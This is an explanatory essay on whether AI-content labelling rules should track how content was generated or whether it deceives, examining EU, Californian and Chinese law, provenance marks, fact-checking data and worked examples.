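# Should AI-content labels track how content was generated or whether it deceives?

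## What can an AI-content label tell people, and what can make one compulsory?

An AI-content label is a notice, or a hidden signal in a file, indicating that an artificial intelligence (AI) system generated or altered text, images, audio or video. Until recently, companies decided for themselves whether to use most such labels, but several governments now require them. China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025, and the European Union's since 2 August 2026. Companies whose AI systems were already on the EU market got an extension to 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. State legislators then rewrote it, and the new version took effect as soon as it became law on 30 September, according to the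 law firm Morrison Foerster in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

With duties in force in all three places, companies need an answer to the once mostly academic question of whether labels should be compulsory for AI-generated content or for deceptive content. A method-based rule requires a mark or label on content that AI generated or altered, whether or not it misleads anyone. A deception-based rule requires a label on content that is likely to mislead its audience, whatever tool made it. The difference is easy to miss because both rules cover the example most people have in mind, a fake video of a politician. They differ on an AI drawing of a dragon, which only a method-based rule covers, and on a real photograph with a false caption, which only a deception-based rule covers. Legislators do not always choose the rule that matches their concern. The Commission says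 the EU duties are meant to reduce deception, impersonation and fraud, among other risks, but one of those duties also covers AI content that is unlikely to deceive anyone, such as the dragon drawing.

*Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a 2023 MIT policy brief by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, argues that anyone proposing labels should first decide which of two goals the labels serve. One is to tell viewers how content was made or edited, without judging whether it is harmful. The other is to make content less likely to mislead people, whether or not AI was involved. David Rand, one of the brief's four authors, told MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, that plenty of AI-generated content misleads nobody and that people also produce plenty of misleading content without AI. The brief says a labelling programme could pursue both goals, but that the choice affects how platforms should treat labelled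 posts. A platform that labels posts as false might reasonably show them to fewer people, while one that only reports the use of AI probably should not, because many of the labelled posts will be harmless or useful.

### Visible labels and machine-readable marks

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear without a tool, such as the words "AI-generated" under a picture or a spoken announcement at the start of a recording. Chinese law calls this an "explicit label". The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) called it a "manifest disclosure" and required it to be conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person.

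A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file that software can read and people normally do not notice. The Chinese term is "implicit label" and the Californian term is "latent disclosure". The mark is no use to a viewer until a program finds it and displays the result, which is why the EU obliges companies to supply a means of detection along with the mark. Under EU law, the provider, the body that puts an AI system on the market under its name, must build in the machine-readable mark. The deployer, the body that uses the system professionally, must add a visible label where the law requires one, and the European Commission states explicitly that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark for this.

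Machine-readable marks come in several forms, two of which matter most here. The first is provenance metadata, which is data attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was changed. The text of California's new law, as published by CalMatters (2026), describes a record that can hold the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The best-known technical standard, C2PA (from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), adds a cryptographic signature so that software can check whether anyone has tampered with the record. Metadata can show that content came from a camera as well as that it came from an AI system. But because metadata is stored alongside the content, a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

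A watermark is a machine-readable mark embedded in the image, sound or text itself, for example by slightly changing the brightness of many pixels. It stays with the content when somebody copies it, though heavy editing can damage it, and it usually holds far less information than a metadata record. Wittenberg and colleagues noted that newspapers often use "watermarking" for all of these techniques, including visible captions.

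The choice between visible and hidden signals also affects how people see unlabelled content. If some pictures carry an "AI-generated" notice, people may infer that pictures without one are genuine or human-made. This inference, known as implied authenticity, is unsafe wherever labelling is patchy. California's 2024 act required large AI companies to offer their users a visible label. The 2026 rewrite dropped that requirement and kept the hidden mark. In the bill analysis that CalMatters reproduces, the rewrite's author lists implied authenticity among the risks that the original act did not address.

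### The trigger and the wording

Anyone who drafts a labelling rule must decide what makes a label compulsory (the trigger) and how to word the label. Public debate tends to treat these as one decision. The trigger can be AI use, likely deception, or some mix. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how content was made. A harm label, such as "misleading" or "false", warns about the content's reliability. The 2023 brief called the goal behind such warnings "impact-based". *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) switched to "harm-based", the term researchers now tend to use.

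A law can combine any trigger for labeling with any label wording. The familiar combination is a method-based trigger with a process label, so that every AI picture carries the words "AI-generated". A legislature could use the same trigger with a harm label and require "this image may mislead you" on every AI picture. No principle of drafting prevents this, though the warning would be strange on a picture of a dragon.

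Fact-checking applies a harm label to content that is likely to deceive. Community Notes, on the social network X, is a voluntary scheme of roughly this type. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note once enough raters from different sides of the political spectrum agree on it. In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (2024), Leibowicz, who works on media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, pointed to Community Notes as a way to label content for accuracy and context as well as for AI use. She considers "AI or not" an inadequate test for what deserves a label.

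The remaining pairing, a process label triggered by likely deception, appears in EU law. The law defines a deep fake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing subjects and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A deployer who makes one must disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. The duty applies only when both AI use and a false appearance are present, but the required disclosure covers only the AI use, so viewers must work out for themselves what, if anything, is false.

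Small differences in wording can shift a label from one type to the other. The 2023 brief reports a survey in which some of its authors asked people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China how well nine possible labels described twenty kinds of content. Respondents most consistently matched "AI-generated", "Generated with an AI tool" and "AI-manipulated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading. They matched "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" therefore seems to change the label from a warning to a description of technique. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that mentioning AI draws people's attention to the tool and away from everything else about the content. Translation can also change how people read a label. Chinese respondents took "artificial" without "intelligence" to mean that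 a human had made the content.

This is a little awkward for the EU, whose law uses the phrase "artificially generated or manipulated". But the law requires deployers to disclose that fact, not to repeat the phrase, and readers are less likely to misunderstand a picture labelled "AI-generated" than one labelled with the statute's wording.

### Four meanings of "misleading"

A deception-based rule needs some account of deception, and "misleading" can mean at least four things.

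Content can deceive people about who or what made it. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a newspaper podcast in which AI clones the voices of the regular presenters. Even if every news item is correct, listeners are still wrong about who is talking.

It can also mean that people wrongly believe a depicted event happened. They are often also wrong about who or what made the content, but not always. For example, viewers of a staged street fight may correctly believe that someone filmed real people with an ordinary camera, but mistake the fight for a real one.

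A message can also make a false claim, whether a person or an AI wrote it and whether or not it includes a picture. Even a genuine image can illustrate a false claim. Finally, people often say "misleading" when they mean that somebody intends to deceive. Intent is a fact about a person, and a liar can start a post that thousands of people then share because they believe it.

The European Commission makes some of these distinctions in its account of deep fakes. It separates authenticity, whether content is genuinely what it purports to be in its source or making, from truthfulness, whether what it represents is correct. Content that falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful can count as a deep fake. Authenticity in this sense also covers whether an event unfolded as shown, so it combines two kinds of mistake that are worth keeping separate, since a viewer can wrongly believe that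 a camera recorded an event and still be right about what happened. The test is objective, so a deployer can make a deep fake without meaning to deceive anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results.

Arguments about whether an AI image is misleading often go unresolved because one person is thinking about the event and the other about the maker, and both can be right.

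### Five test cases

The two kinds of rule, and the four meanings, give different results in the following cases. The third case assumes that no AI function in the editing software is in use, an assumption that now requires more care.

| Case | AI used? | False impression of the maker? | False impression of the event? | False claim in the message? | Intent to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI video of a politician giving a speech she never gave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the words | Likely, not certain |
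| 2. A genuine old photo of a flood, presented as today's | No | No | The flood is real, the date wrong | Yes | Varies from one sharer to the next |
| 3. A false scene that somebody composed by hand in ordinary editing software | No | Yes, if viewers take it for a photograph | Yes | Depends on the caption | Likely, not certain |
| 4. A realistic AI illustration beside a true report | Yes | Yes, if readers take it for a photograph | The event is real, the details invented | No | Usually none |
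| 5. A reporter's article that AI rewrote and an editor checked | Yes | Perhaps, about who chose the words | No | No, if the check worked | None |

The invented speech is the easy case, and both kinds of rule cover it. Leibowicz describes a real example, a deepfake that circulated the day after President Biden announced that he was ending his 2024 campaign. It showed him cursing about his opponents, alongside a fake label of the broadcaster PBS. Viewers could be wrong about both the event and which organisation was responsible for the footage, and PBS had to put out a statement about its supposed role. A fabricated speech may still describe a politician's policies accurately, for example if a synthetic version of her recites her real manifesto word for word.

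The flood photo involves no AI, so a method-based rule does not apply to it, but a person who sees it and cancels a journey has still made a mistake. Wittenberg and colleagues put it among the "cheapfakes", meaning genuine material out of context or material altered with conventional editing, which they thought could do as much damage as fully synthetic media. Provenance metadata could help where an AI label would not, because a trustworthy capture date would show how old the picture is.

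Suppose one person spends a weekend making a composite picture of a burning parliament by hand from three photographs, and another gets a near-identical picture from an AI system in ten seconds. Viewers who see either one will believe the same false thing, but a method-based rule would require a label only on the second. Speed and cost may be good reasons to treat the pictures differently, since the second person could make a thousand more in about three hours, but what viewers believe can't justify the difference.

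The four meanings give conflicting answers about the AI illustration. The report is true, but a reader who takes the picture for a photograph is wrong about that and perhaps about some details of the scene. The preprint *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* addresses this combination and the risk that a label about the picture affects what people believe about the text. Whether a deception-based rule should cover the illustration depends on whether its drafters care about what readers believe about the picture or about the report.

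The rewritten article has mixed authorship because a person and an AI system both contributed significantly. The reporter found the facts, the AI system supplied many of the sentences, and the editor checked the result. If the editor checked it properly, the article gives readers no false beliefs about the news, though they may assume that the reporter wrote the words under her name. A rule based only on method would still require a label. The European Commission counts an AI-altered newspaper article as a text that needs no visible label if the editor exercises real control and the publisher takes legal responsibility for it.

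## What is the case for each kind of rule?

A method-based rule treats the two pictures of a burning parliament differently even though they would fool people equally well. Its defenders can concede this and still prefer the rule, because AI companies can record the use of AI cheaply and early, and nobody has to decide what is true. Defenders of a deception-based rule reply that recording the use of AI cheaply is of little value if that is the wrong thing to label. The strength of this reply depends partly on numbers that researchers have only recently begun to collect.

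### The case for a method-based rule

The company running an AI system can record in a picture's file that AI made it, before anyone posts the picture. Wittenberg and colleagues argue that a cryptographic signature added at creation is harder to evade than software that tries to detect AI content later, and that it doesn't rely on people admitting they used AI. Deception can't always be recorded at creation, because a picture can become deceptive afterward. The old flood photo was accurate when it was taken and became misleading only when somebody gave it a new date.

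A record in the file helps the public only if it leads to a label that people see. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers examined widely viewed posts from October 2025 on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Among the misleading posts with AI-made images or video, only 16.5% carried a visible AI label. (Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably shares of the combined total, since an overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform.) The labels came from platforms' own policies and from creators who added them by choice, at a time when no law required platforms to label AI content systematically. The figure is therefore good evidence against relying on voluntary labeling, but much weaker evidence against a legal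 duty on AI companies. Even with such a duty, a determined deceiver could still look for a tool that leaves no mark.

A method-based rule also keeps officials and platforms out of arguments about truth. Leibowicz says lawmakers treat the use of AI as a proxy. They care about what a change to a video means, but they regulate the technique because they don't want to give a few social media companies more power over what counts as accurate. She thinks this is wise as well as politically convenient. Wittenberg and colleagues add that many people distrust fact-checkers for partisan reasons and might more readily accept a neutral statement about how content was made.

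A rule that uses generation method as a proxy for deception can label harmless content and miss deceptive content. In 2024, Meta put the label "Made with AI" on photographs whose owners had used an AI tool for small jobs such as extending a background. After complaints, it changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested that the amount of AI editing would help decide what got a label. Leibowicz points out that the amount is a poor guide too, since one AI-generated swear word in otherwise genuine footage of President Biden could give a false picture of his temperament. A method-based rule with no minimum threshold would cover that video, but a threshold added to spare the background edits could exempt it. According to *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), TikTok exempts edits that leave the core meaning unchanged.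 That seems sensible, but it requires someone to judge meaning, which is some of the work the method-based rule was supposed to avoid.

Timing is a stronger point in the rule's favour. Fact-checkers have to find a post, research it and publish a verdict, and by then many people will have seen it. A mark in the file from the start can produce a label for the first viewer. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market. An early "AI-generated" label might have been enough there, because the story depended on people taking the picture for a photograph. Such a label would do much less against a false claim that doesn't depend on the picture, although fact-checkers would be late to that claim too.

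Finally, people may want to know where content came from even when it is accurate. Wittenberg and colleagues accept that telling them may be valuable in itself. The US Federal Communications Commission, in a 2024 proposal that Leibowicz quotes, said voters "deserve to know if the voices and images in political commercials are authentic". Science Feedback calls consistent AI labelling a basic requirement of users' right to be informed. It gives the example of a YouTube channel featuring "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated avatar with a white coat and fake diplomas. In a video with 61,700 views and no AI label, the avatar told viewers that honey can raise testosterone in humans. Even if the advice had been sound, viewers who followed it because they thought a doctor gave it would have had a fair complaint.

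Wanting to know something doesn't by itself justify a law. Viewers might also like to know whether a photographer cropped a picture or how many takes an interview needed. The best argument for AI labels is that realistic AI content implies something false about its origin, such as that a doctor exists or that a camera was present, and viewers can't easily check. This is a good reason to label Dr Navarro, but not a drawing of a dragon.

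### The case for a deception-based rule

If the purpose of labels is to stop people being misled, the obvious rule is to label whatever misleads them, including cheapfakes. Some platforms already use a similar test. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that in March 2025, X's policy prohibited media likely to cause widespread confusion or serious harm, whether synthetic, manipulated or shared out of context, and explicitly allowed manipulated media that deceived nobody. That policy is a ban rather than a labelling rule, but a legislature could use the same test to decide what must be labelled.

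Somebody then has to decide what is misleading, and critics worry about who that will be. Leibowicz proposes sharing that power widely. Besides Community Notes, she points to TrustNet, an MIT-led project whose browser extension lets anyone mark online content as accurate or inaccurate and shows users the assessments of people they trust. This works well for voluntary labels, but compulsory labels are harder because a court deciding whether somebody broke the law needs one answer, and TrustNet is designed to let different users see different ones.

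A rule based on deception must also specify who attaches the label. If the duty fell on the person posting, liars would have to disclose their own deception, and people who share a false story in good faith wouldn't know there was anything to disclose. In practice, the duty would have to fall on a platform or reviewer, usually after the post has appeared. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raises the question of whether labels should depend on intent to deceive or on the potential to deceive regardless of intent. Intent is a poor criterion for reviewers working at scale because, as Science Feedback explains, they cannot formally identify it from isolated posts. They can still consider what a post is likely to make people believe.

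A deception-based rule spares harmless uses of AI, which are common even among the AI content that fact-checkers investigate. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact that raised the possibility of AI use. They judged that 66 of the items had very little or no potential to cause specific harm, and they want policy to separate harmful from inconsequential content. Fact-checkers presumably skip most AI content that is plainly fictional, so the harmless share of all AI content is likely to be higher.

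The same data cause some difficulty for a deception-based rule, though. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues classed 94 of the 112 items as substantively false or misleading but only 46 as having substantive potential for specific harm. A deception-based rule would therefore cover at least 48 items without that potential. Legislators could add a harm test, but 24 of the 66 low-risk items were rated low-risk because evidence showed that too few people had believed the claim, which nobody can know when a post first appears.

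People might also pay more attention to labels if there were fewer of them. Wittenberg and colleagues warn of "banner blindness", in which users gradually stop noticing a warning they see all the time, and add that conspicuous labelling could make AI-generated media seem normal. But when warnings are rare, readers may assume that anything without one has passed a check. A method-based rule carries a similar risk, since it leaves every misleading post made without AI unlabelled.

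### An invented count of 10,000 posts

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 posts are AI-made, and that 150 of those and 350 of the other 7,000 mislead people.

| Rule | Labels | On misleading posts | On other posts | Misleading posts without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method-based, every AI post labelled | 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 | 350 |
| Method-based, 16.5% of AI posts labelled | 495 | 25 | 470 | 475 |
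| Deception-based, perfect | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception-based, reviewers reach one in five misleading posts | 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 |

A complete method-based rule puts 95% of its labels on posts that mislead nobody and still misses 70% of the misleading ones. It does far worse than a perfect deception-based rule, but it reaches more misleading posts than a deception-based rule with limited staff (150 versus 100). It also labels 2,850 posts that mislead nobody, and whether that is a serious drawback depends on what readers take the labels to mean. The second row applies Science Feedback's labelling rate equally to misleading and harmless AI posts, which is an assumption made without evidence.

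Two inputs drive most of this. Write *a* for the share of posts that are AI-made, *p* for the share of AI-made posts that mislead and *q* for the share of other posts that mislead. With complete labelling, a fraction *p* of the AI labels land on misleading posts, and the fraction of all misleading posts that get a label is

$$\frac{ap}{ap + (1-a)q}.$$

In the example, *p* and *q* are both 5%, so an AI-made post is as likely to mislead as any other and the label carries no information about deception. The formula then reduces to *a*, or 30%. If AI use doubled to 60% of posts and nothing else changed, the rule would label 60% of misleading posts, but 95% of its labels would still be on posts that mislead nobody. If instead AI-made posts misled people 15% of the time, with *a* still at 30% and *q* at 5%, the rule would label 450 of 800 misleading posts and the label would be a useful clue to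 deception.

AI use is evidence that a post misleads only if AI accounts for a larger share of misleading posts than of all posts. Judged only by how many misleading posts get labelled, human reviewers do better than a rule that labels every AI-generated post if the share of misleading posts they label is larger than the share made with AI.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Science Feedback's project supplies some real inputs. Its fact-checkers estimated how many posts contained misinformation, then looked for AI-made images or video in the misleading ones. Multiplying the two shares gives these approximate numbers per 10,000 posts:

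| Platform | Misleading posts | With AI-made images or video | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,500 | 600 | 1,900 |
| Facebook | 1,490 | 104 | 1,386 |
| YouTube | 1,230 | 234 | 996 |
| X | 1,060 | 47 | 1,013 |
| Instagram | 770 | 20 | 750 |
| LinkedIn | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The researchers found these 10,000 posts by searching for posts about health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine, partly with terms common in false stories. They also gave widely viewed posts more weight, so the sample does not represent an ordinary feed. They left AI-written text out of the AI count because it is hard to recognise by eye, so the true AI shares are probably higher, especially on platforms with a lot of text.

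Even so, AI's share of the misleading posts was 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube and 7% or less elsewhere. Reviewers who reached 20% of misleading posts would therefore label more of them than a fully enforced method-based rule on every platform except TikTok, though only slightly more on YouTube. It is unclear whether reviewers could reach that many.

More recent figures come from fact-checkers themselves. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes monthly figures from fact-checking organisations across Europe. EDMO (2025) counted AI-made or AI-altered content in 12% of fact checks in October 2025 (210 of 1,722), then a record. EDMO (2026) reported 16% for December (252 of 1,605) and 17% for February (211 of 1,253). The share was 15% in September 2026 (235 of 1,525), according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). It is higher in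 Britain, where Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

EDMO gets its figures from a monthly questionnaire to member organisations, one of the people involved told the EESC, an EU advisory body. The figures are shares of what fact-checkers chose to investigate, and they may overstate AI's share if a striking AI video is likelier to get attention than a dull false statistic. For AI to account for most of the falsehoods circulating in Europe, fact-checkers would have to be far more likely to overlook AI content than other falsehoods. A rule that covers only AI content therefore currently misses most falsehoods.

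We still need to know how often AI-made posts mislead compared with others. Science Feedback looked for AI only in misleading posts, so its data can't show this. On TikTok, AI use would be a sign of deception if AI accounted for a smaller share of all comparable posts than the 24% it accounts for among misleading ones. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 posts were AI-made and 2,500 were misleading, then 600 of the AI posts would be misleading, against 1,900 of the other 9,000. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates AI's share of posts in general, at about 12% of images and 1% of texts about the 2024 US election on X. Comparing that 12% with X's 4.4% in the European data wouldn't show that AI posts are less likely to mislead, because the first figure is a share of images, the second is a share of misleading posts of every format, and they come from different countries and years.

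### Is a method-based rule neutral about truth?

A method-based rule is neutral in the sense that the people who apply it do not judge whether content is true, however readers interpret the label. Defenders sometimes need the stronger claim that the label does not affect whether readers believe the content, which is doubtful. In the five-country survey by Wittenberg and colleagues, respondents said that both process labels and harm labels would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers rated labelled headlines as less accurate, even when they were true, although they did not equate "AI-generated" with "false". In contrast, *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images changed beliefs about how the images were made but did not affect how truthful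 they seemed.

If readers do trust every post less when it has an AI label, the 2,850 sound posts in the invented count lose credibility along with the 150 misleading ones, so labels cannot protect people from false posts this way without harming true ones. This loss of trust would hardly be an accident, since legislators adopted labelling rules expecting labels to help people spot misinformation, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

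Readers could avoid this problem by using the information selectively. Learning that Dr Navarro is an avatar removes a reason to believe her about honey, but learning that AI made the illustration beside a true news report removes no reason to believe the report. The stronger claim of neutrality depends on readers making that distinction while scrolling, which no legislature can require them to do.

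### Can people judge deception consistently?

Fact-checkers can agree, up to a point, on how to classify posts. In Science Feedback's project, one fact-checker in each country classified every post and a second independently classified a random fifth. They agreed 85% of the time across five categories: misinformation, credible, borderline, abusive and unverifiable. Many of the disagreements were about whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which would not affect warning labels because neither kind of post would get one.

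Raw agreement can overstate how reliable reviewers are, however. If only 5% of posts are misleading, two reviewers who each flag 5% at random will agree on about 90% of posts, nearly always because neither flagged anything. Agreement by chance is less likely with Science Feedback's five categories, but a legislator would want to know how often the second reviewer confirmed a finding of misinformation, which can't be worked out from the 85% figure.

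How many posts a rule against deception covers also depends heavily on how it defines deception. The project counted a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a verifiably false or misleading claim that might cause public harm. It classed posts that fed a misleading story without an outright falsehood as borderline, such as one insinuating that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly controlled the Polish government. Many people would call that post deceptive, but a rule limited to verifiable claims would not cover it. Adding borderline and abusive posts raises TikTok's total from 25% to 43%, so a small change in a law's wording could bring in many more posts.

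The fact-checkers also worked in favourable conditions. They had written definitions that they had refined after pilot tests, and when two of them disagreed, they discussed the case and agreed on a final answer. Their decisions did not reduce any post's audience, and they faced no pressure from politicians. Their consistency therefore supports a narrow deception-based rule for checkable claims, with published definitions and examples, more than a general power to label whatever misleads. Even if trained colleagues agree, the person who wrote the post, or a judge, might not reach the same verdict.

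But when a file has no mark from its source, reviewers applying a method-based rule can find it harder to tell whether AI was used than whether the post is true. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 items, all of them false in some way. Full Fact was unequivocal that AI was involved in only 33 of them and close to certain in another 13. The comparison is a little unfair, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims they can settle.

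## What does EU law require?

EU law combines rules based on how content was generated with rules based on whether it deceives. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark the systems' output, even when it is harmless. Organisations that use those systems must visibly label only deep fakes and some text about matters of public interest. The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains a test that applies whatever tool was used, but it covers only very large online platforms and search engines, which can decide not to label at all.

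| Who | What triggers the rule | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of an AI system, Article 50(2) | The system generated or altered an image, audio, video or text | Must add a machine-readable mark and supply a means of detection |
| Deployer of images, audio or video, Article 50(4) | AI use, plus a false appearance of being authentic or truthful | Must disclose the AI use visibly or audibly |
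| Deployer of text, Article 50(4) | AI use in text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility | Must disclose the AI use visibly or audibly |
| Very large platform or search engine, DSA Article 35(1)(k) | An image, audio or video, made with any tool, that falsely appears authentic or truthful | May add prominent markings to reduce risk |

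Most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed the guidelines' formal adoption, and with it the date from which they apply, until every translation was ready. The Commission now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

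### Hidden marks on nearly all AI output

AI providers must make sure their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. This requirement applies regardless of what people might believe about the content. An AI-generated drawing of a dragon needs a mark, and so does an AI-generated fantasy novel or a picture that combines AI output with a person's own work. The law exempts standard editing, such as correcting spelling.

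The risk of deception does affect what the rule covers and how strictly it applies, though. The European Commission reasons that marks exist to reduce deception by helping people recognise AI content, and it leaves out several kinds of output that have little to do with that aim, including source code, very short text such as image captions, messages that only machines read, and some technical material that stays inside a company. A navigation system built into a car may use a less robust form of metadata if its output can't leave the car, because the risk of deception is low. A provider can settle these questions once, when it designs the system, and never has to judge whether a particular picture will fool someone. The rule therefore keeps the main practical advantage of a method-based approach.

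A hidden mark alone does very little for someone looking at a picture. Under Article 50(5), people must get the information no later than their first exposure to the content. For hidden marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment someone opens a detection tool to verify the content, which a viewer who suspects nothing won't do. Platforms could read the marks and show everyone a label, and the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. But a platform that only distributes other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to do either.

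### The four parts of the deep-fake test

Visible labels on images, audio and video depend on the Act's definition of a deep fake, which the Commission breaks into four criteria. Content must meet all of them. (The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, lists only three, because it folds the list of possible subjects into another criterion.)

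The content must bear an "appreciable" resemblance to its subject. The European Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, which the deployer assesses by comparing distinctive features. An exact copy isn't necessary.

The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission interprets well beyond the word's ordinary meaning. Under its reading, a person, object or event qualifies if it could plausibly exist or have existed. Dr Navarro, the avatar who recommended honey on YouTube, would therefore qualify even though there is no such doctor. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without machines would not, as long as they have no potential to mislead. The Commission justifies its reading by the purpose of the law, and it is right that a believable invented person can deceive people as effectively as a copy of a real one. A narrower reading would exempt every fake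 doctor who doesn't resemble a real person. Still, the word in the statute is "existing", and a company facing a fine over an avatar that resembles no actual person would have an obvious argument in court.

The possible subjects are persons, objects, places, entities and events. "Persons" includes voices and performances, "objects" includes artworks and consumer goods, and "entities" means animals and other living things. This list covers almost everything realistic, so the criterion excludes almost nothing that met the previous one.

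That leaves false appearance, the criterion on which most real disputes are likely to turn. The Commission explains it largely through examples:

| A deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|
| An AI picture in an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is | A real car against an AI-generated landscape, if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car |
| A podcast that clones the voices of its regular presenters | Cloned voices for fictional characters in an audiobook, if nobody is deceived about who is narrating |
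| A film with a digital replica of a dead actor | A film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie |
| A realistic video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech | A cartoon, made with AI, of an existing picture of a historical event |

The Commission seems to be asking whether AI changed something that the audience relies on, since the amount of AI work doesn't explain these results. Generating a whole landscape behind a car may change far more of the picture than smoothing the car's paintwork, but people look at a car advertisement to learn about the car. For the same reason, the Commission accepts that an advertiser can extend a background with little effect on what people believe, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may well affect what they believe.

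The test for a deep fake has no harm threshold. One of the Commission's examples is an altered image of two real footballers in front of a building that resembles a stadium. It is hard to see how believing it would harm anyone. Yet it can need the same label as a fake speech on the eve of an election, so the label doesn't help viewers tell harmful fakes from harmless ones.

### Who might be fooled

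Because the test ignores the deployer's intentions, its result depends heavily on the audience. For chatbots, which have their own disclosure rule, the Commission uses the standard of an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant. It rejects that standard for deep fakes. Deployers must consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. Content that would mislead only these groups may still count as a deep fake.

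Someone on an open social network might mistake almost any realistic picture for a photograph. A cautious deployer will therefore label almost everything realistic that it posts there, so the deception test will lead to much the same labels as a method-based one. The results will differ when the picture is obviously unreal or the context is clear to everybody.

A deployer that shows a video only to subscribers or puts it in a staff newsletter need not assume that the public will see it. If a subscriber copies the video and posts it publicly without a label, it may reach the people whom the test protects, but nobody has broken Article 50. The deployer could not reasonably have expected the copy, and the subscriber isn't a deployer because they didn't use an AI system.

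### Art and satire

If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples of such works include films with de-aged actors, AI music in the style of an existing artist, and an altered picture of a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his decisions.

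The word "evidently" narrows the lighter regime considerably. The ordinary duty applies if the audience may be unsure what kind of work it is looking at, and a work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. The Commission refuses the lighter regime to images with no satirical or fictional purpose that show celebrities doing things they never did, to realistic AI scenes of the Holocaust on social media, and to a synthetic influencer who only tests a sponsored product.

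The lighter regime has a purpose even when everybody knows that a film is fiction, because viewers can still be wrong about how it was made. They know that the detective on the screen is invented, but may still believe that an actor gave the performance. If knowing that the story is fiction ruled out this mistake, nothing in the film would falsely appear authentic, so it would contain no deep fake and the regime would be redundant. The Act treats the mistake as worth correcting, but not by interrupting the film.

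### Text that nobody answers for

The rule for written text has no false-appearance test. A deployer must disclose AI use in text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, which the Commission takes to include politics, public health and consumer safety, among other topics. The rule covers, for example, an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and an AI-generated storm warning that a meteorological institute posts on social media. It does not cover a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. Even if the storm warning is accurate, the institute must disclose that AI wrote it, unless somebody has reviewed it.

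To qualify for that exception, the text must have undergone human review or editorial control, and somebody must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and to examine the substance, at minimum by checking facts. A spelling check is not enough, and neither is an editorial policy that nobody applied to the article. The publisher must use the label if a second AI system edits the text and a human editor only glances at the grammar, or if AI makes any change of substance after the editor has approved the article.

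The responsible person or organisation must carry ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission also says their identity and contact details should be public and easy to find, for example in a website's terms and conditions or a printed publication's colophon.

AI use brings a text within the rule, and using little AI or deceiving nobody does not exempt it. An article written entirely by AI can go unlabelled if it was properly reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, while one in which AI altered a few passages may need a label because nobody checked them. The exemption is partly related to deception, since proper review should make errors rarer. But the Act does not require a label when an honest mistake gets past a proper review, and the requirement of editorial responsibility does little directly for accuracy. It mainly gives a misled reader someone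 to complain to or sue, so the text rule is best described as tracking accountability.

This is a reasonable basis for a rule, but a partisan website could exploit it by appointing an editor who reads every AI-written article carefully and knowingly approves the misleading ones. An authority could reply that the editor hadn't really checked the facts, but it might then have to show that the facts were wrong. A method-based rule was supposed to keep officials from having to make that kind of judgement.

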